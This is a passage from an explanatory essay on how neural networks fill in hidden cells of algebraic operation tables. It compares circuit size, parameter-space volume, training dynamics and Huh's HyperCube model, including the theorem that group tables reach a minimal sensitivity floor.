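Circuit size also fits the results for polynomials somewhat better. Any circuit for these tables has to convert arbitrary symbols into numbers, which it can do with look-up tables. For a sum in disguise, h(g₁(x) + g₂(y)), the same look-ups can apply g₁ and g₂, and a final look-up can apply h. The circuit for x⁷ + y⁷ therefore has the same structure as the one for x + y, despite the longer formula. The polynomial x³ + xy² + y isn't a sum in disguise, so its circuit needs at least one more round of calculation. Combining two elements of S₅ isn't a sum in disguise either, but networks do learn it, and it takes only a few hundred gates once the symbols have been converted.

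This comparison is rough because it relies on plausible circuits rather than the smallest ones. It doesn't explain why networks needed more data for 2x + y than for x + y, since both have the same plan. An extra round of calculation also seems too small a difference to explain why networks failed on x³ + xy² + y with 95 per cent of the table visible.

Depth also matters, because Jacot's networks can be as deep and wide as necessary, while the transformers in the table experiments have one or two layers. A better measure for these transformers might be the size of the smallest circuit with the same depth, built from operations that a transformer carries out easily. On that measure, adding angles on a circle could need a smaller circuit than working with binary digits.

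Program length may suit larger models better. A language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers uses the same weights for every step, so it can repeat a step without more weights, just as a program can repeat a step without more code. Musat counts this as a form of looping. Ebtekar and colleagues likewise argue that attention and reasoning modes are moving leading models towards universal computation.

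## Are simple functions common among random networks, and does training pick them?

The results on small weights compare the best network for each function. Another possible mechanism depends on how many networks compute each function. Many parameter settings can compute the same function, and if simple functions have far more settings than complex ones, most networks that fit the visible cells may compute a simple completion. Researchers call this the volume hypothesis, where a function's volume is the share of parameter space in which the network computes it.

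### A toy count

Suppose a network has two inputs, four hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit has two incoming weights and one outgoing weight, and each of these 12 weights can be −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3¹² = 531,441 settings. If a function needs only one unit, that unit's three weights are fixed and the other units' outgoing weights must be 0. The other units' six incoming weights then have no effect, so they can take any of 3⁶ = 729 combinations. Any of the four units can compute the function, so 4 × 729 = 2,916 settings produce it.

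| Different units the function needs | Free weights | Ways to place the units | Settings, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 2,916 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 972 |
| 3 | 2 | 24 | 216 |
| 4 | 0 | 24 | 24 |

A one-unit function has about 120 times as many settings as a four-unit function, but there are many more four-unit functions. In total, 104,976 settings have four nonzero outgoing weights and 52,488 have exactly one, so a random draw is more likely to use all four units than just one.

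*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) shows the same effect with programs. Suppose every string of 100 bits is equally likely, and a machine ignores whatever follows the first "END". A 20-bit program leaves 80 bits free, so its share of the strings is 2⁻²⁰, the weight it would have in the universal prior. If the machine accepted only strings without spare bits, each program would have one string, and short programs would lose their advantage. The preference for simple functions therefore depends on how parameters map to functions.

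### Why complex functions can't be common

Leonid Levin's coding theorem gives the general form of this relationship for universal machines. If random bits serve as the program, the probability of an output is 2^(−K), up to a constant factor. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) proposed a weaker version for ordinary maps from inputs to outputs. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, apply it to networks, with the parameters as the input and the function as the output:

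P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b).

Here P(f) is the probability that random parameters produce the function f, K̃ is a computable estimate of its Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b depend on the map but not on f.

Such a limit holds because probabilities can be turned into code lengths. A program could try every setting of the parameters, count how often each function appears, and give a function with probability P a code of about log₂(1/P) bits. That code and a description of the network's design together specify the function. A function with high probability therefore has a short description, as long as the design does too.

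A short program for an operation doesn't guarantee it a large volume. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) notes that even an unbiased map, which makes every function equally likely, would satisfy the bound. Even in biased maps, many simple outputs are rare, according to *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022). *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) traces these rare outputs to unusually simple inputs, of which there are few.

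Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any prior counts as a preference for simplicity in some language, because one can always choose a language that gives the most likely objects the shortest codes. The claim that networks favor simple functions is therefore circular unless complexity is measured independently of the network.

### Boolean functions with seven inputs

Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are 0s and 1s, allow a test with an independent measure of simplicity. In 2019, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis reported that random networks produced simple Boolean functions exponentially more often than complex ones, and that how they drew the parameters made little difference. Mingard and colleagues explain that, because of this, nobody could vary the preference for simple functions enough to find out whether it was the reason networks generalised.

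Mingard and colleagues tested several spreads of the starting weights in networks with 10 layers of 40 units and the tanh activation function, which squeezes each unit's output between −1 and 1. With seven binary inputs, there are 128 possible cases and 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, functions. They wrote each function as a string of 128 answers and estimated its complexity with a Lempel–Ziv measure, which is low when later parts of the string repeat earlier ones. They drew 100 million random networks at each spread. With a spread of 1, simple functions were much more common than complex ones. With a spread of 8, the networks were in a "chaotic" regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and the bias toward simple functions was weaker.

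They also trained 1,000 networks of each kind on 64 of the 128 cases until they made no training errors. On simple targets, the networks with the smaller spread made far fewer errors on the other 64 cases. These networks typically learned functions simpler than the target, while the chaotic networks typically learned more complex ones. On very complex targets, both kinds did badly.

The chaotic networks' preference was not weak in absolute terms. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so the important quantity is the total probability at each level of complexity. If P(f) is proportional to 2^(−αK), this total is proportional to

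2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K).

With α = 1, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity has the same total probability. With α = 0.8, the 100-bit level has 2²⁰ (about a million) times the total probability of the simplest level. Mingard and colleagues found an almost flat distribution when the spread was 1 and a strong tilt towards complex functions when it was 8.

The cancellation matters because complex functions can fit the visible cases by chance, and about one in 2⁶⁴ of them fits 64 cases. If all levels of complexity have equal total probability, the chance fits at one level have about 2⁻⁶⁴ of that probability, while a target with a complexity of 30 bits has 2⁻³⁰ alone. With a weaker preference for simplicity, the complex levels start with so much more probability that their chance fits can outweigh the target. In another test, Mingard and colleagues discarded every function above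 a chosen limit of complexity. Raising the limit beyond the target's complexity barely affected the networks with a spread of 1, because they rarely produced the extra functions.

Changing the spread of the starting weights also changes the path of training, so these comparisons don't isolate volume. In a more direct argument, Mingard and colleagues multiplied the measured probability at each level of complexity by an estimate of how well functions at that level fit the data, without simulating training. The result predicted the main trends in what trained networks found, but not every detail, and they allow that gradient descent may add further biases.

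The Lempel–Ziv complexity measure wouldn't transfer to operation tables with arbitrary symbols. If we list the cells of the modulo-97 addition table with its symbols in scrambled order, the measure detects hardly any repetition and the table scores as almost random, though it can be described in only 705 bits.

### Narrow networks inside wide ones

Buzaglo and colleagues replace complexity with the size of the smallest suitable network. Their learner draws networks at random until one fits all the training examples. If a random network computes the target with probability p, the learner will probably find a fit within about 1/p draws. It is therefore choosing from about 1/p functions, all drawn without reference to the data, and the Occam bound applies with ln(1/p) in place of K ln 2. An error rate below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, takes at most

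(ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε

examples. The learner has no explicit preference for simplicity, but a target with a large volume needs few examples.

To estimate p, they suppose that a narrow network computes the target. A wide network also computes the target if some of its units copy the narrow network and the rest are disconnected, as in the toy count. Copying a narrow network with fewer units fixes fewer of the wide network's weights.

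A network with three hidden units can compute addition modulo 97. This construction and its bit counts were calculated directly, not taken from published results. Each symbol's incoming weight is its number, so the units receive the sum s. They output s, s − 96 and s − 97, with negative values replaced by 0. The first output minus 97 times the second plus 97 times the third is the remainder r. Each candidate answer c then gets the score 2cr − c², which is highest when c = r.

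The three-unit network has 973 parameters. In a network with 128 hidden units, the other 125 units must have outgoing weights of 0 to all 97 answers, which fixes another 12,125 parameters. The construction uses 435 different values, so each fixed parameter takes about 8.8 bits and the total is about 115,000 bits, more than it takes to list the whole table. Buzaglo and colleagues show that giving each unit an adjustable scale greatly reduces the number of bits, because a single 0 can then switch a unit off. The total here falls to about 9,600 bits, which is still too many for the bound to guarantee anything when half the table is visible.

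Their main theorem is for weights with a finite number of possible values. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) extends the result to deep networks with continuous weights. Any exact setting of continuous weights has zero volume, so the narrow network has to keep working when its weights change slightly. The three-unit network is fragile because its highest score can be 9,216 while the runner-up has 9,215, and a tiny relative error can then change the answer. The rotation circuit uses more units but can give the right answer a wider margin, so it might occupy more of the weight space than a network with fewer units.

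Madhow and Wang also prove that a random network that fits all the labels, including false ones, can still be right on most new cases if the false labels are few enough relative to the data. They prove this by attaching a small memorising component to the narrow network, much as a program for addition can include a list of exceptions. The result is consistent with Power and colleagues' finding that networks can tolerate false training answers.

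These results don't contradict Musat's partial negative result for random weights, which concerns looped networks of growing size.

### Searching at random

Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of random search and called it Guess and Check. Buzaglo and colleagues report that in these small experiments, the networks found this way generalised about as well as those trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples. The method is limited to a few dozen examples. A random yes-or-no function fits n examples with probability 2^(−n), so a learner without a useful bias would need about four billion guesses to fit 32 examples.

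Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and came to the opposite conclusion. They kept only SGD runs with no training errors and avoided weight decay and other aids to generalisation. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reports that their random networks generalised worse than SGD-trained ones, and that they attribute the earlier result to the choice of initialisation and the way the loss was normalised. Making networks wider helped SGD but not random search. However, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated volumes with much more training data and found that typical networks with low training loss often generalised at least as well as trained ones.

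Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They used networks whose weights were all −1 or 1, and estimated volumes with the Wang–Landau algorithm instead of drawing random weights until some fit the training data. The algorithm flips a few weights at a time and counts its visits to each combination of training and test accuracy. It penalizes combinations it has visited often, and the penalties needed to make it visit all combinations equally often give their relative volumes.

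For their base network and the MNIST images of handwritten digits, the results were as follows.

| Training images | Typical random network that fits them | Trained by gradient descent | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The gap was smaller with 600 images than with 30 for all three network designs and both image collections, though it didn't shrink at every step. Both sides were partly right, since typical networks generalise far above the 10 per cent chance level, and training adds something that volume doesn't explain, at least up to 600 images.

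### Volume on operation tables

Random search is impractical for a table as large as addition modulo 97. A transformer's random weights have the same distribution for every symbol, so the roughly 2⁴⁹⁸ tables made by renaming the symbols are equally likely. The probability that a random draw produces any particular one is therefore at most about 1 in 10¹⁵⁰.

In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) estimated volumes of weight space with a relative of the Wang–Landau algorithm. They used a one-layer transformer on three operations modulo 67, with half of each table visible, and kept the weights within the range that normal training reaches. For x + y and x² + y, typical networks with a very low training loss filled in the hidden half correctly. For x³ + xy² + y, typical networks did not, although some reached about 20 per cent accuracy, compared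 with 1.5 per cent for guessing.

This is the most direct evidence for the volume hypothesis on operation tables. It also counts against program length as the explanation, because all three formulas are short, but training fails on the one whose correct completion isn't typical. Only the first two formulas are equivalent to sums, so volume agrees with the best predictor from the earlier experiments. However, three tables are a small sample, and Zhang and colleagues sorted networks by accuracy, not by complexity. Their result doesn't show why the correct completions of the first two tables have so much volume.

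Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, found what looks like the opposite on arithmetic modulo 97. They moved away from a trained network in 500 random directions and measured how far they could go before the training loss rose above 0.01. Between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, the training loss hardly changed and accuracy on the hidden cells rose sharply, but the volume of the low-loss region around the network steadily shrank.

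Both results can be true because Fan and colleagues measured the region around one solution, while Zhang and colleagues estimated the total over all solutions. Many small regions can have a large combined volume, as Fan and colleagues note. Their method also misses any part of a region that a straight line from the network can't reach, and the longest of the 500 distances dominates the estimate. Still, their result rules out the simple explanation that a network generalises when it moves from a small region into a larger one.

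### Memorising comes first

The volume of parameter space that solutions occupy does not easily explain why generalisation is delayed. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary training reached a low loss with poor accuracy on the hidden cells, even though typical networks with the same loss already generalised. Training reached memorising solutions first, although they occupied much less volume. No region of low volume separated them from the generalising solutions, so the delay was not caused by the need for an improbable jump.

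Zhang and colleagues compare this to glass, which forms when a liquid cools too quickly for its molecules to settle into a crystal. In *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026), Chan, Zhang and colleagues tested the comparison on x² + y modulo 67. The distance the weights moved over 20 passes through the data fell about a hundredfold within the first 100 passes and kept falling afterwards. Whenever the network's path became nearly straight, Chan and colleagues then randomly swapped about 1 per cent of the weights within each layer. This substantially shortened the delay, although one might expect it to damage what the network had learned. Adding large random noise had a similar effect.

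A swap changes neither the weight norm nor the volume of any solution. These experiments therefore suggest that volume influences where a network can end up and the path determines how long it takes to get there.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, can also affect which solution a network reaches. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) describes networks trained on 20 per cent of the addition table modulo 127. They found solutions made of waves, as in the rotation circuit, at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, but memorised at 0.005. The table, the visible share and the network were the same, so the volumes of parameter space that the solutions occupy can't explain the difference. The effect appears near the smallest amount of data that allows generalisation, where a small change in training could plausibly decide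 the outcome.

### Low-hanging fruit

The essay *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* gives a reason why gradient descent would favour some solutions over others of equal or greater volume. Gradient descent follows immediate reductions in the loss, so it should favour solutions built from parts that are useful on their own. Suppose one method helps only once 20 yes-or-no parameters are all right, while another consists of two separately useful parts with 10 parameters each. Both methods fix 20 parameters, so they have the same volume. But guessing the first takes about 2²⁰, or a million, attempts, while guessing the two parts separately takes about 2 × 2¹⁰, or 2,000. By this argument, training could even favour a more complex method over a simpler one that it can't learn in stages.

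The rotation circuit fits this description, because each frequency separately favours the right answer. Varma and colleagues also note that the generalising circuit keeps getting stronger long after the network has learned its training cells. This would be strange if the network had found a complete rule by chance. In the essay's experiment with modular addition, the frequencies did appear in sequence, but often two or three appeared at nearly the same time. A purely greedy search with independent parts wouldn't produce so many of these clusters, and the essay acknowledges that this complicates its account.

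The argument may also explain why memorising comes first, since each stored answer lowers the loss immediately, while a half-formed rule may lower it very little. But it doesn't explain why the network later stops relying on stored answers. Weight decay or volume remains a better candidate explanation for that.

### Separating volume from path

One test would compare volumes with training outcomes on a very small table. In the five-letter puzzle, about one random table in 5¹⁷ (763 billion) fits the 17 visible cells. Random guessing is barely practical at that size, but Wang–Landau sampling could estimate the volumes of addition and its rival for a small network. Training thousands of networks from random starts would then show how often each completion appears. If volume determines the outcome, these frequencies should match the volumes. Mingard and colleagues cite *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*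 as evidence of approximate agreement of this kind on other tasks.

A second kind of test keeps the table and the network fixed and varies only how learning proceeds, through the learning rate, the starting point or random swaps. If learning eventually reaches the same completion in every case, these changes affect only how long it takes. In Varma and colleagues' experiments with small training sets, the starting point affected the outcome, which suggests that such changes can affect more than the delay.

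The clearest test of the two explanations would use visible cells that fit two rules, one with a larger volume that is useful only once the network has learned all of it, and one with a smaller volume that the network can learn in parts. The network should complete the table with the first rule if the volume hypothesis is right, and with the second if the low-hanging fruit argument is right. The experimenter would have to measure both volumes before training, because the rule that is easier to learn might also have the larger volume.

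## Can a learner be built to prefer algebraic rules?

With ordinary networks, researchers have to work out after training which completions it favours. They can instead choose the preference first and build a learner around it. Huh (2025) did this for groups in *Discovering Group Structures via Unitary Representation Learning*, starting from an older problem in which a built-in preference already works well.

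### Why low rank doesn't help

The older problem is matrix completion, or filling the gaps in a grid of ordinary numbers, such as customers' ratings of films. If the first two rows are 1, 2, 3 and 2, 4, 6, and the third is 3, 6 and a blank, the natural choice is 9, because every row is then a multiple of the first. The completed grid has rank 1, where rank is the smallest number of grids, each a column times a row, that add up to the whole. Methods for matrix completion try to fill the gaps so that the rank is low.

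Weight decay can supply this preference. Suppose a learner writes the grid M as a product of two matrices, A and B, and weight decay penalises the sum of the squares of their entries. Among all pairs whose product is M, the smallest penalty is twice the sum of M's singular values, which measure the sizes of the simple, rank-one grids that add up to M. Huh (2026), in *Open Problem*, describes the sum of singular values as a smooth but inexact substitute for rank.

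An operation table contains symbols, so we first have to convert it to numbers. For each symbol c, we make a grid with a 1 in every cell where the table contains c and a 0 everywhere else. In a group's table, each symbol occurs once in every row and column, so the grid for c has a single 1 in each row and column, and no row is a linear combination of the others. For addition modulo 97, the grid's rank is therefore 97, the highest possible.

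The same holds for every table without repeats in any row or column, which mathematicians call a Latin square. Rank therefore can't distinguish addition from its rival in the five-letter puzzle, or from a random Latin square. Minimizing rank can even lead to wrong entries, since a learner could lower the rank by filling the hidden cells with repeats. The standard theory of matrix completion gives no guarantee for such tables unless the whole table is visible.

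### A matrix for each symbol

Huh's model, HyperCube, gives each of the n symbols three n × n matrices, one for each role it can play: A_a when a is the row, B_b when b is the column and C_c when c is the answer. The score for a∘b = c is

T(a, b, c) = (1/n) Tr(A_a B_b C_c),

where Tr is the trace, so the score is the average diagonal entry of the product. It should be 1 for the right answer and 0 for every other. For 97 symbols, the matrices have about 2.7 million entries in total.

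Addition modulo 2, the group with two elements, is an example. Let I be the matrix with rows 1 0 and 0 1, which changes nothing, and let X be the matrix with rows 0 1 and 1 0, which swaps two entries. I represents the symbol 0 and X represents the symbol 1 in all three roles. Swapping twice restores the original order, so XX = I.

| Cell | Product for answer 0 | Score | Product for answer 1 | Score |
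|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0∘0 | III = I | 1 | IIX = X | 0 |
| 0∘1 | IXI = X | 0 | IXX = I | 1 |
| 1∘0 | XII = X | 0 | XIX = I | 1 |
| 1∘1 | XXI = I | 1 | XXX = X | 0 |

If 1∘1 is hidden, these matrices fill it in correctly, because the matrices for 1 as a row and 1 as a column appear in other cells. But other matrices also fit the three visible cells, including some that give 1∘1 = 1. Because the model can reproduce any table, something besides fit to the visible cells must favor matrices like I and X.

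That reason is a penalty on sensitivity, meaning how much the scores change when the matrices change slightly. A small change in A_a affects the score in proportion to the product B_b C_c, so large products make the model sensitive. For a cell with a∘b = c, the penalty is

‖A_a B_b‖² + ‖B_b C_c‖² + ‖C_c A_a‖²,

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M divided by n. In the example, every product is I or X, and both have ‖M‖² = 1. Each cell therefore costs 3, and the whole table costs 12.

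Another solution works as a look-up table. B_b stores column b of the table, A_a selects a row and C_c selects an answer. This gives the same scores, but its penalty, calculated directly, is at least 15.1 however we scale the matrices. The penalty therefore favours I and X over the look-up table.

The sensitivity penalty also has the opposite effect to weight decay on rank. Huh compared the two on the operation table for the group of rearrangements of three objects, with 60 per cent of the 36 cells visible. Without a penalty, the model memorised the visible cells and did not generalise. With the sensitivity penalty, it also memorised first, but after about 200 steps the singular values of its matrices suddenly moved to a common value and it filled in the hidden cells correctly. Weight decay instead pushed some singular values to zero. The model trained with weight decay gave the right answers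 on this table, but its scores were inexact. On addition modulo 6, its accuracy on the hidden cells was only about 60 per cent.

After a change of coordinates, the trained matrices were a representation of the group, as researchers have also found in some standard networks. They were unitary, meaning they preserve lengths, as rotations and reflections do. The model also handled operations that aren't groups. For subtraction modulo 6, it used the same matrices as for addition, with some transposed, since a − b = c is the same equation as a = b + c. For a² + b² modulo 6, it gave 2 and 4 the same matrix, because they have the same square modulo 6.

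HyperCube works better with full matrices than with diagonal ones. Huh also tried adding up simple cubes, the method behind tensor rank, which amounts to restricting HyperCube to diagonal matrices. Diagonal matrices give the same product in either order, and this version did reasonably well only on modular addition.

### Faster, and sometimes with less data

Huh then tested HyperCube on the operations of Power and colleagues, which have 97 to 120 symbols. It filled in the hidden cells perfectly from about 18 per cent of the table for x + y, x − y, x/y, x² + y², the group S₅, and aba⁻¹ on S₅. It needed much more of the table for aba on S₅, for the mixed operation that depends on whether y is odd, and for the higher-degree polynomials.

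A second version, HyperCube-SE, uses one set of matrices for all three roles. It needed only about 5 per cent of the table to learn group operations, or about 470 cells modulo 97. Sharing matrices strengthens the preference for true groups, because an operation like subtraction needs different matrices in different roles. HyperCube-SE did worse than the first version on the complicated polynomials.

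According to Huh's poster for the paper, HyperCube reached perfect accuracy on S₅ in about a hundredth of the steps the transformer needed, and HyperCube-SE was about ten times faster than HyperCube. HyperCube-SE's thousandfold speed-up is relative to the transformers of 2022, whose delay other researchers have since shortened considerably. It is also measured in training steps, which involve different amounts of computation in the two models. Still, each HyperCube run took only a few minutes on one graphics processor.

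The advantage in accuracy is smaller. Huh describes the first version as comparable to the transformers or slightly better on most operations. Its main advantage is speed. The large reduction in data comes from the version with shared matrices and applies to groups. The number of symbols, n, must be set in advance, and the model's size grows as n³. Keeping only a band of entries around each matrix's diagonal reduces this to n², with similar results.

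### The 3n² floor

In *Functional Compression as Occam's Razor* (2025, revised November 2026), Huh, Horesh and Jeong explain why the penalty favours groups. They define a table's algebraic complexity as the lowest sensitivity at which the model can reproduce every cell exactly, and prove that it is never below 3n² for a table with n symbols. A Latin square reaches this bound exactly when it is isotopic to a group, meaning that separately renaming its rows, columns and answers can turn it into a group's table.

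The number 3 is easiest to understand when the matrices are single positive numbers x, y and z. The score for the right answer is xyz = 1, and the penalty is (xy)² + (yz)² + (zx)². These three terms have a product of 1, so their average is at least 1 and their sum is at least 3. Huh and colleagues prove the same inequality for matrices, and summing it over n² cells gives the floor. A table reaches the floor only if every cell has a penalty of exactly 3.

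First, at the floor, B_b C_c must align with the conjugate transpose of A_a, because any part of it that points in another direction adds sensitivity without contributing to the score. The same is true when the three matrices exchange roles.

Alignment in single cells then constrains the whole table. Every row symbol meets every column symbol, so each matrix has to be aligned in many cells at once. This forces all the matrices that the table uses to have the same rank r, and the sensitivity is then at least

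3n² × (n/r)^(1/3).

It can fall to 3n² only if r = n, so the penalty favours full rank, whereas weight decay favours low rank. At full rank, with all the matrices equal in size, they must also be unitary.

The last step is associativity. Once the matrices are aligned and unitary, A_a B_b is the conjugate transpose of the matrix for the answer a∘b. We can rename the rows and columns of any Latin square so that it has an identity element. A change of coordinates then gives each symbol g a single matrix ρ(g) that serves in all three roles (transposed when g is the answer), and

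ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(a∘b).

Matrix multiplication is associative, so (x∘y)∘z and x∘(y∘z) both have the matrix ρ(x)ρ(y)ρ(z). Different symbols must have different matrices, because otherwise two answers would score 1 in the same cell. The two expressions are therefore the same symbol, so the operation is associative, and an associative Latin square with an identity is a group.

Conversely, every group reaches the floor if each symbol's matrix records how that symbol rearranges the group's elements, as the matrices I and X do. Huh and colleagues checked their main theorems with Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

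For a Latin square that isn't isotopic to a group, the theorem guarantees a gap above the floor but doesn't give its size. In one example with six symbols, training ended at a sensitivity of about 145, compared with a floor of 108. At least 80 of the 216 ordered triples of symbols violate associativity, no matter how we rename this table to give it an identity. Huh and colleagues trained the model on every Latin square with an identity on five or six symbols (115 tables, not counting renamings) and on 200 larger ones. Tables with more violations tended to have higher sensitivity, though no theorem yet explains this trend.

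By direct calculation, the look-up solution has a complexity of at most 3n² × n^(1/3) for any Latin square with n symbols. With 97 symbols, algebraic complexity therefore ranges from 28,227 for a group to at most about 129,700, so the most complex Latin square is less than five times as complex as a group.

### Tables with repeats

Many operations repeat answers within a row. At the floor, two columns that agree in one row must agree in every row, because A_a B_b then equals A_a B_b′, and cancelling the unitary matrix A_a gives B_b = B_b′. Likewise, two rows that agree in one column must agree in every column. After we merge identical rows and columns, the remaining table must be part of some group's table, up to renaming. This condition is necessary but not always sufficient, because the matrices must also fit into n dimensions.

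We can apply the rule directly to arithmetic modulo 97.

| Operation | Equal answers in one row | The same two columns in another row | Reaches the floor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | none | | yes |
| x⁷ + y⁷ | none | | yes |
| x² + y² | row 0, columns 1 and 96: both 1 | row 1: both 2 | yes |
| (x + y)² | row 0, columns 1 and 96: both 1 | row 1: 4 and 0 | no |
| xy | row 0, columns 1 and 2: both 0 | row 1: 1 and 2 | no |
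| x³ + xy² + y | row 1, columns 0 and 96: both 1 | row 0: 0 and 96 | no |

In the table for x² + y², columns 1 and 96 are identical, and the matrices for addition reproduce the table at the floor if each symbol uses the matrix of its square. Multiplication does not reach the floor, but only because of its zeros. Huh and colleagues give a smaller example, the minimum of two binary digits. This operation is associative, but it does not reach the floor because the rows of its table are 0, 0 and 0, 1.

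The rule also settles the five-letter puzzle. Row m and column m are fully visible, and each contains five different letters, so no completion can have identical rows or columns. Only a Latin square isotopic to a group can then reach the floor of 75. Of the two Latin squares that fit the visible entries, only addition qualifies, because no renaming turns the other into addition. Algebraic complexity therefore singles out addition from all 390,625 completions, which Kolmogorov complexity can't do reliably for such a small table.

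### Group structure is not the same as a short program

A Latin square with the lowest possible penalty always has a fairly short description. With 97 symbols, the only group up to relabelling is addition modulo 97, so the description needs only the addition program and three keys that match the row, column and answer labels to numbers. Together these take about 1,700 bits. Nearly all Latin squares of this size need at least 35,800 bits, according to a standard lower bound on their number. Huh and colleagues say the penalty favours tables with economical descriptions without explicitly minimising description length.

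An operation with a short description doesn't always reach the floor. The polynomial x³ + xy² + y, for example, can be described in fewer than 735 bits but does not reach it. In Huh's measurements, high-degree polynomials had much higher algebraic complexity than groups, and the more complex an operation was, the worse the model did on its hidden cells. A learner like this would be a poor choice for tables whose rules are short but not group-like.

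Algebraic complexity also doesn't reflect some differences in description length. Addition with three unrelated keys takes about 1,000 bits more to describe than addition with one, but both are exactly at the floor. Its ranking of operations also doesn't match the share of the table that transformers need to learn them. Transformers needed 30 per cent for each of x² + y², (x + y)² and xy, although only x² + y² reaches the floor.

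The definition doesn't involve a universal computer, so nobody can make a rival table count as simple by building it into the reference machine. But the choice of model can favor some tables in a similar way. HyperCube's basic operation is matrix multiplication, which is associative, so associative tables get a low penalty. The theorem shows that a smooth penalty can pick out groups exactly, without searching through tables or testing associativity cell by cell, but it doesn't give a reason to expect groups in the data.

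### How many cells would be enough?

The theorem applies to fully visible tables. It identifies the table with the lowest complexity but does not prove that training on part of a table will find it. In May 2026, Huh posed this missing step as an open problem. He asked whether the solution with the lowest penalised loss will, with high probability, complete a group's table perfectly from a random sample of about n log n cells, where n is the number of symbols. The sample size can be any constant multiple of n log n. With natural logarithms and a constant of one, the sample for 97 symbols would be about 444 of the 9,409 cells, or 4.7 per cent.

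Random sampling makes n log n a natural target, because that is roughly how many cells it takes for every row to appear. With 444 random cells, about one row, one column and one answer are still completely hidden on average. The first version of HyperCube has separate matrices for rows, so the visible cells give no direct information about a hidden row's matrix, and the constant multiplying n log n would probably have to be larger than one. HyperCube-SE can learn that matrix from the symbol's column. Its 470 cells for modular addition are close to 444, but agreement at one size doesn't establish how the number grows with n.

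The problem still appears to be open. In their November 2026 revision, Huh and colleagues list sample sizes, recovery from partial tables and the convergence of training among the remaining questions.

In *On the Smallest Cayley Table Fill That Uniquely Determines a Group*, Chernev and Chernev (2026) ask how few well-chosen cells determine which group a table belongs to, ignoring the names of its elements. For every group size up to 23, four or fewer cells are enough to identify at least one group of that size. A group with a prime number of elements, such as 97, needs no cells because it is the only group of that size. Their question differs from the completion problem, where nearly all the missing information is about the elements' names.

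### Do standard networks fail at this?

Huh's open problem rests partly on the claim that deep learning "consistently fails to extrapolate exact algorithmic or discrete algebraic rules". In this view, standard training favours smoothness, small norms and low rank, which conflict with the structure of a group. Most of the evidence Huh cites comes from other tasks, such as handling longer inputs than those seen in training.

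The claim is too strong for operation tables. Standard networks complete the tables for modular addition and S₅ without error when trained on enough of the entries. They have trouble with symbols that never appear in training, which is closer to what Huh describes, but the open problem is about hidden cells whose row and column symbols both appear in training.

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, also challenge the theoretical part of the claim. They consider a network with one hidden layer and ask for the smallest weights that give the right answer in every visible cell a lead of at least 1 over every other answer. Several settings of the weights may tie for smallest, and these can disagree about the hidden cells. They prove that for commutative groups, with any fixed share of the table visible, even the worst of these settings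 gets nearly all the hidden cells right as the number of symbols grows.

The first half of their proof bounds the weight norm. A version of the rotation circuit with about log n frequencies computes the whole table with a small norm, so the norm of the smallest-norm solutions can be no larger. The second half is a counting argument, much like the Occam bound but with weight norm in place of bits. There are too few essentially different networks with such small norms for one of them to fit a random sample of cells while being clearly wrong in a fixed share of the table.

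The objective in this proof includes a sum of singular values, which also favours low rank in matrix completion. A preference for low rank fails on the table itself but can work inside a network. The rotation circuit needs only a few frequencies, so its internal matrices can have low rank, and the network's hidden units can combine these few components in ways that a sum of simple grids can't. The network also only has to score the right answer highest, whereas HyperCube has to reproduce every 1 and 0 exactly.

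The theorem describes the smallest weights, which may not be the ones training finds, and it holds only in the limit of large tables. Gu and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 97, with the rows, columns and answers renamed separately at random. All 30 runs generalised, with a median accuracy of 100 per cent. In 24 comparison runs with random Latin squares, accuracy on the hidden cells stayed below 0.14 per cent, which is worse than guessing, because the networks often output symbols that already appeared in the same row or column.

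They also trained networks on tables with 64 symbols, with 30 per cent of the cells visible and six runs for each table.

| Table with 64 symbols | Median accuracy on hidden cells | Runs at 99 per cent or more |
|---|---|---|
| XOR on six-digit binary numbers | 100% | 6 of 6 |
| Addition modulo 64 | 94.9% | 3 of 6 |
| Pairs of numbers, added modulo 8 | 94.1% | 2 of 6 |
| Symmetries of a 32-sided polygon | 87.0% | 1 of 6 |
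| Addition modulo 8 combined with a random Latin square | 23.1% | 1 of 6 |

The networks learned much of every group's table, including that of the polygon's group, which the theorem doesn't cover because it isn't commutative. But many runs got some entries wrong, so Huh's criticism has some merit when data are scarce.

The difference between the two approaches is better described by how much data they need. Gu and colleagues' networks needed about 33 per cent of the addition table for 47 symbols and 20 per cent for 211. The number of cells needed therefore rose from about 730 to 8,900, or roughly as n^1.67. This estimate is rough because it relies on two rounded figures, but it is very close to the n^(5/3) that Mohamadi and colleagues proved is enough for a related network with small weights. Their bound also counts against using these tables to prove that, as Huh hopes, there is a class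 of problems where every guarantee based on norms is empty.

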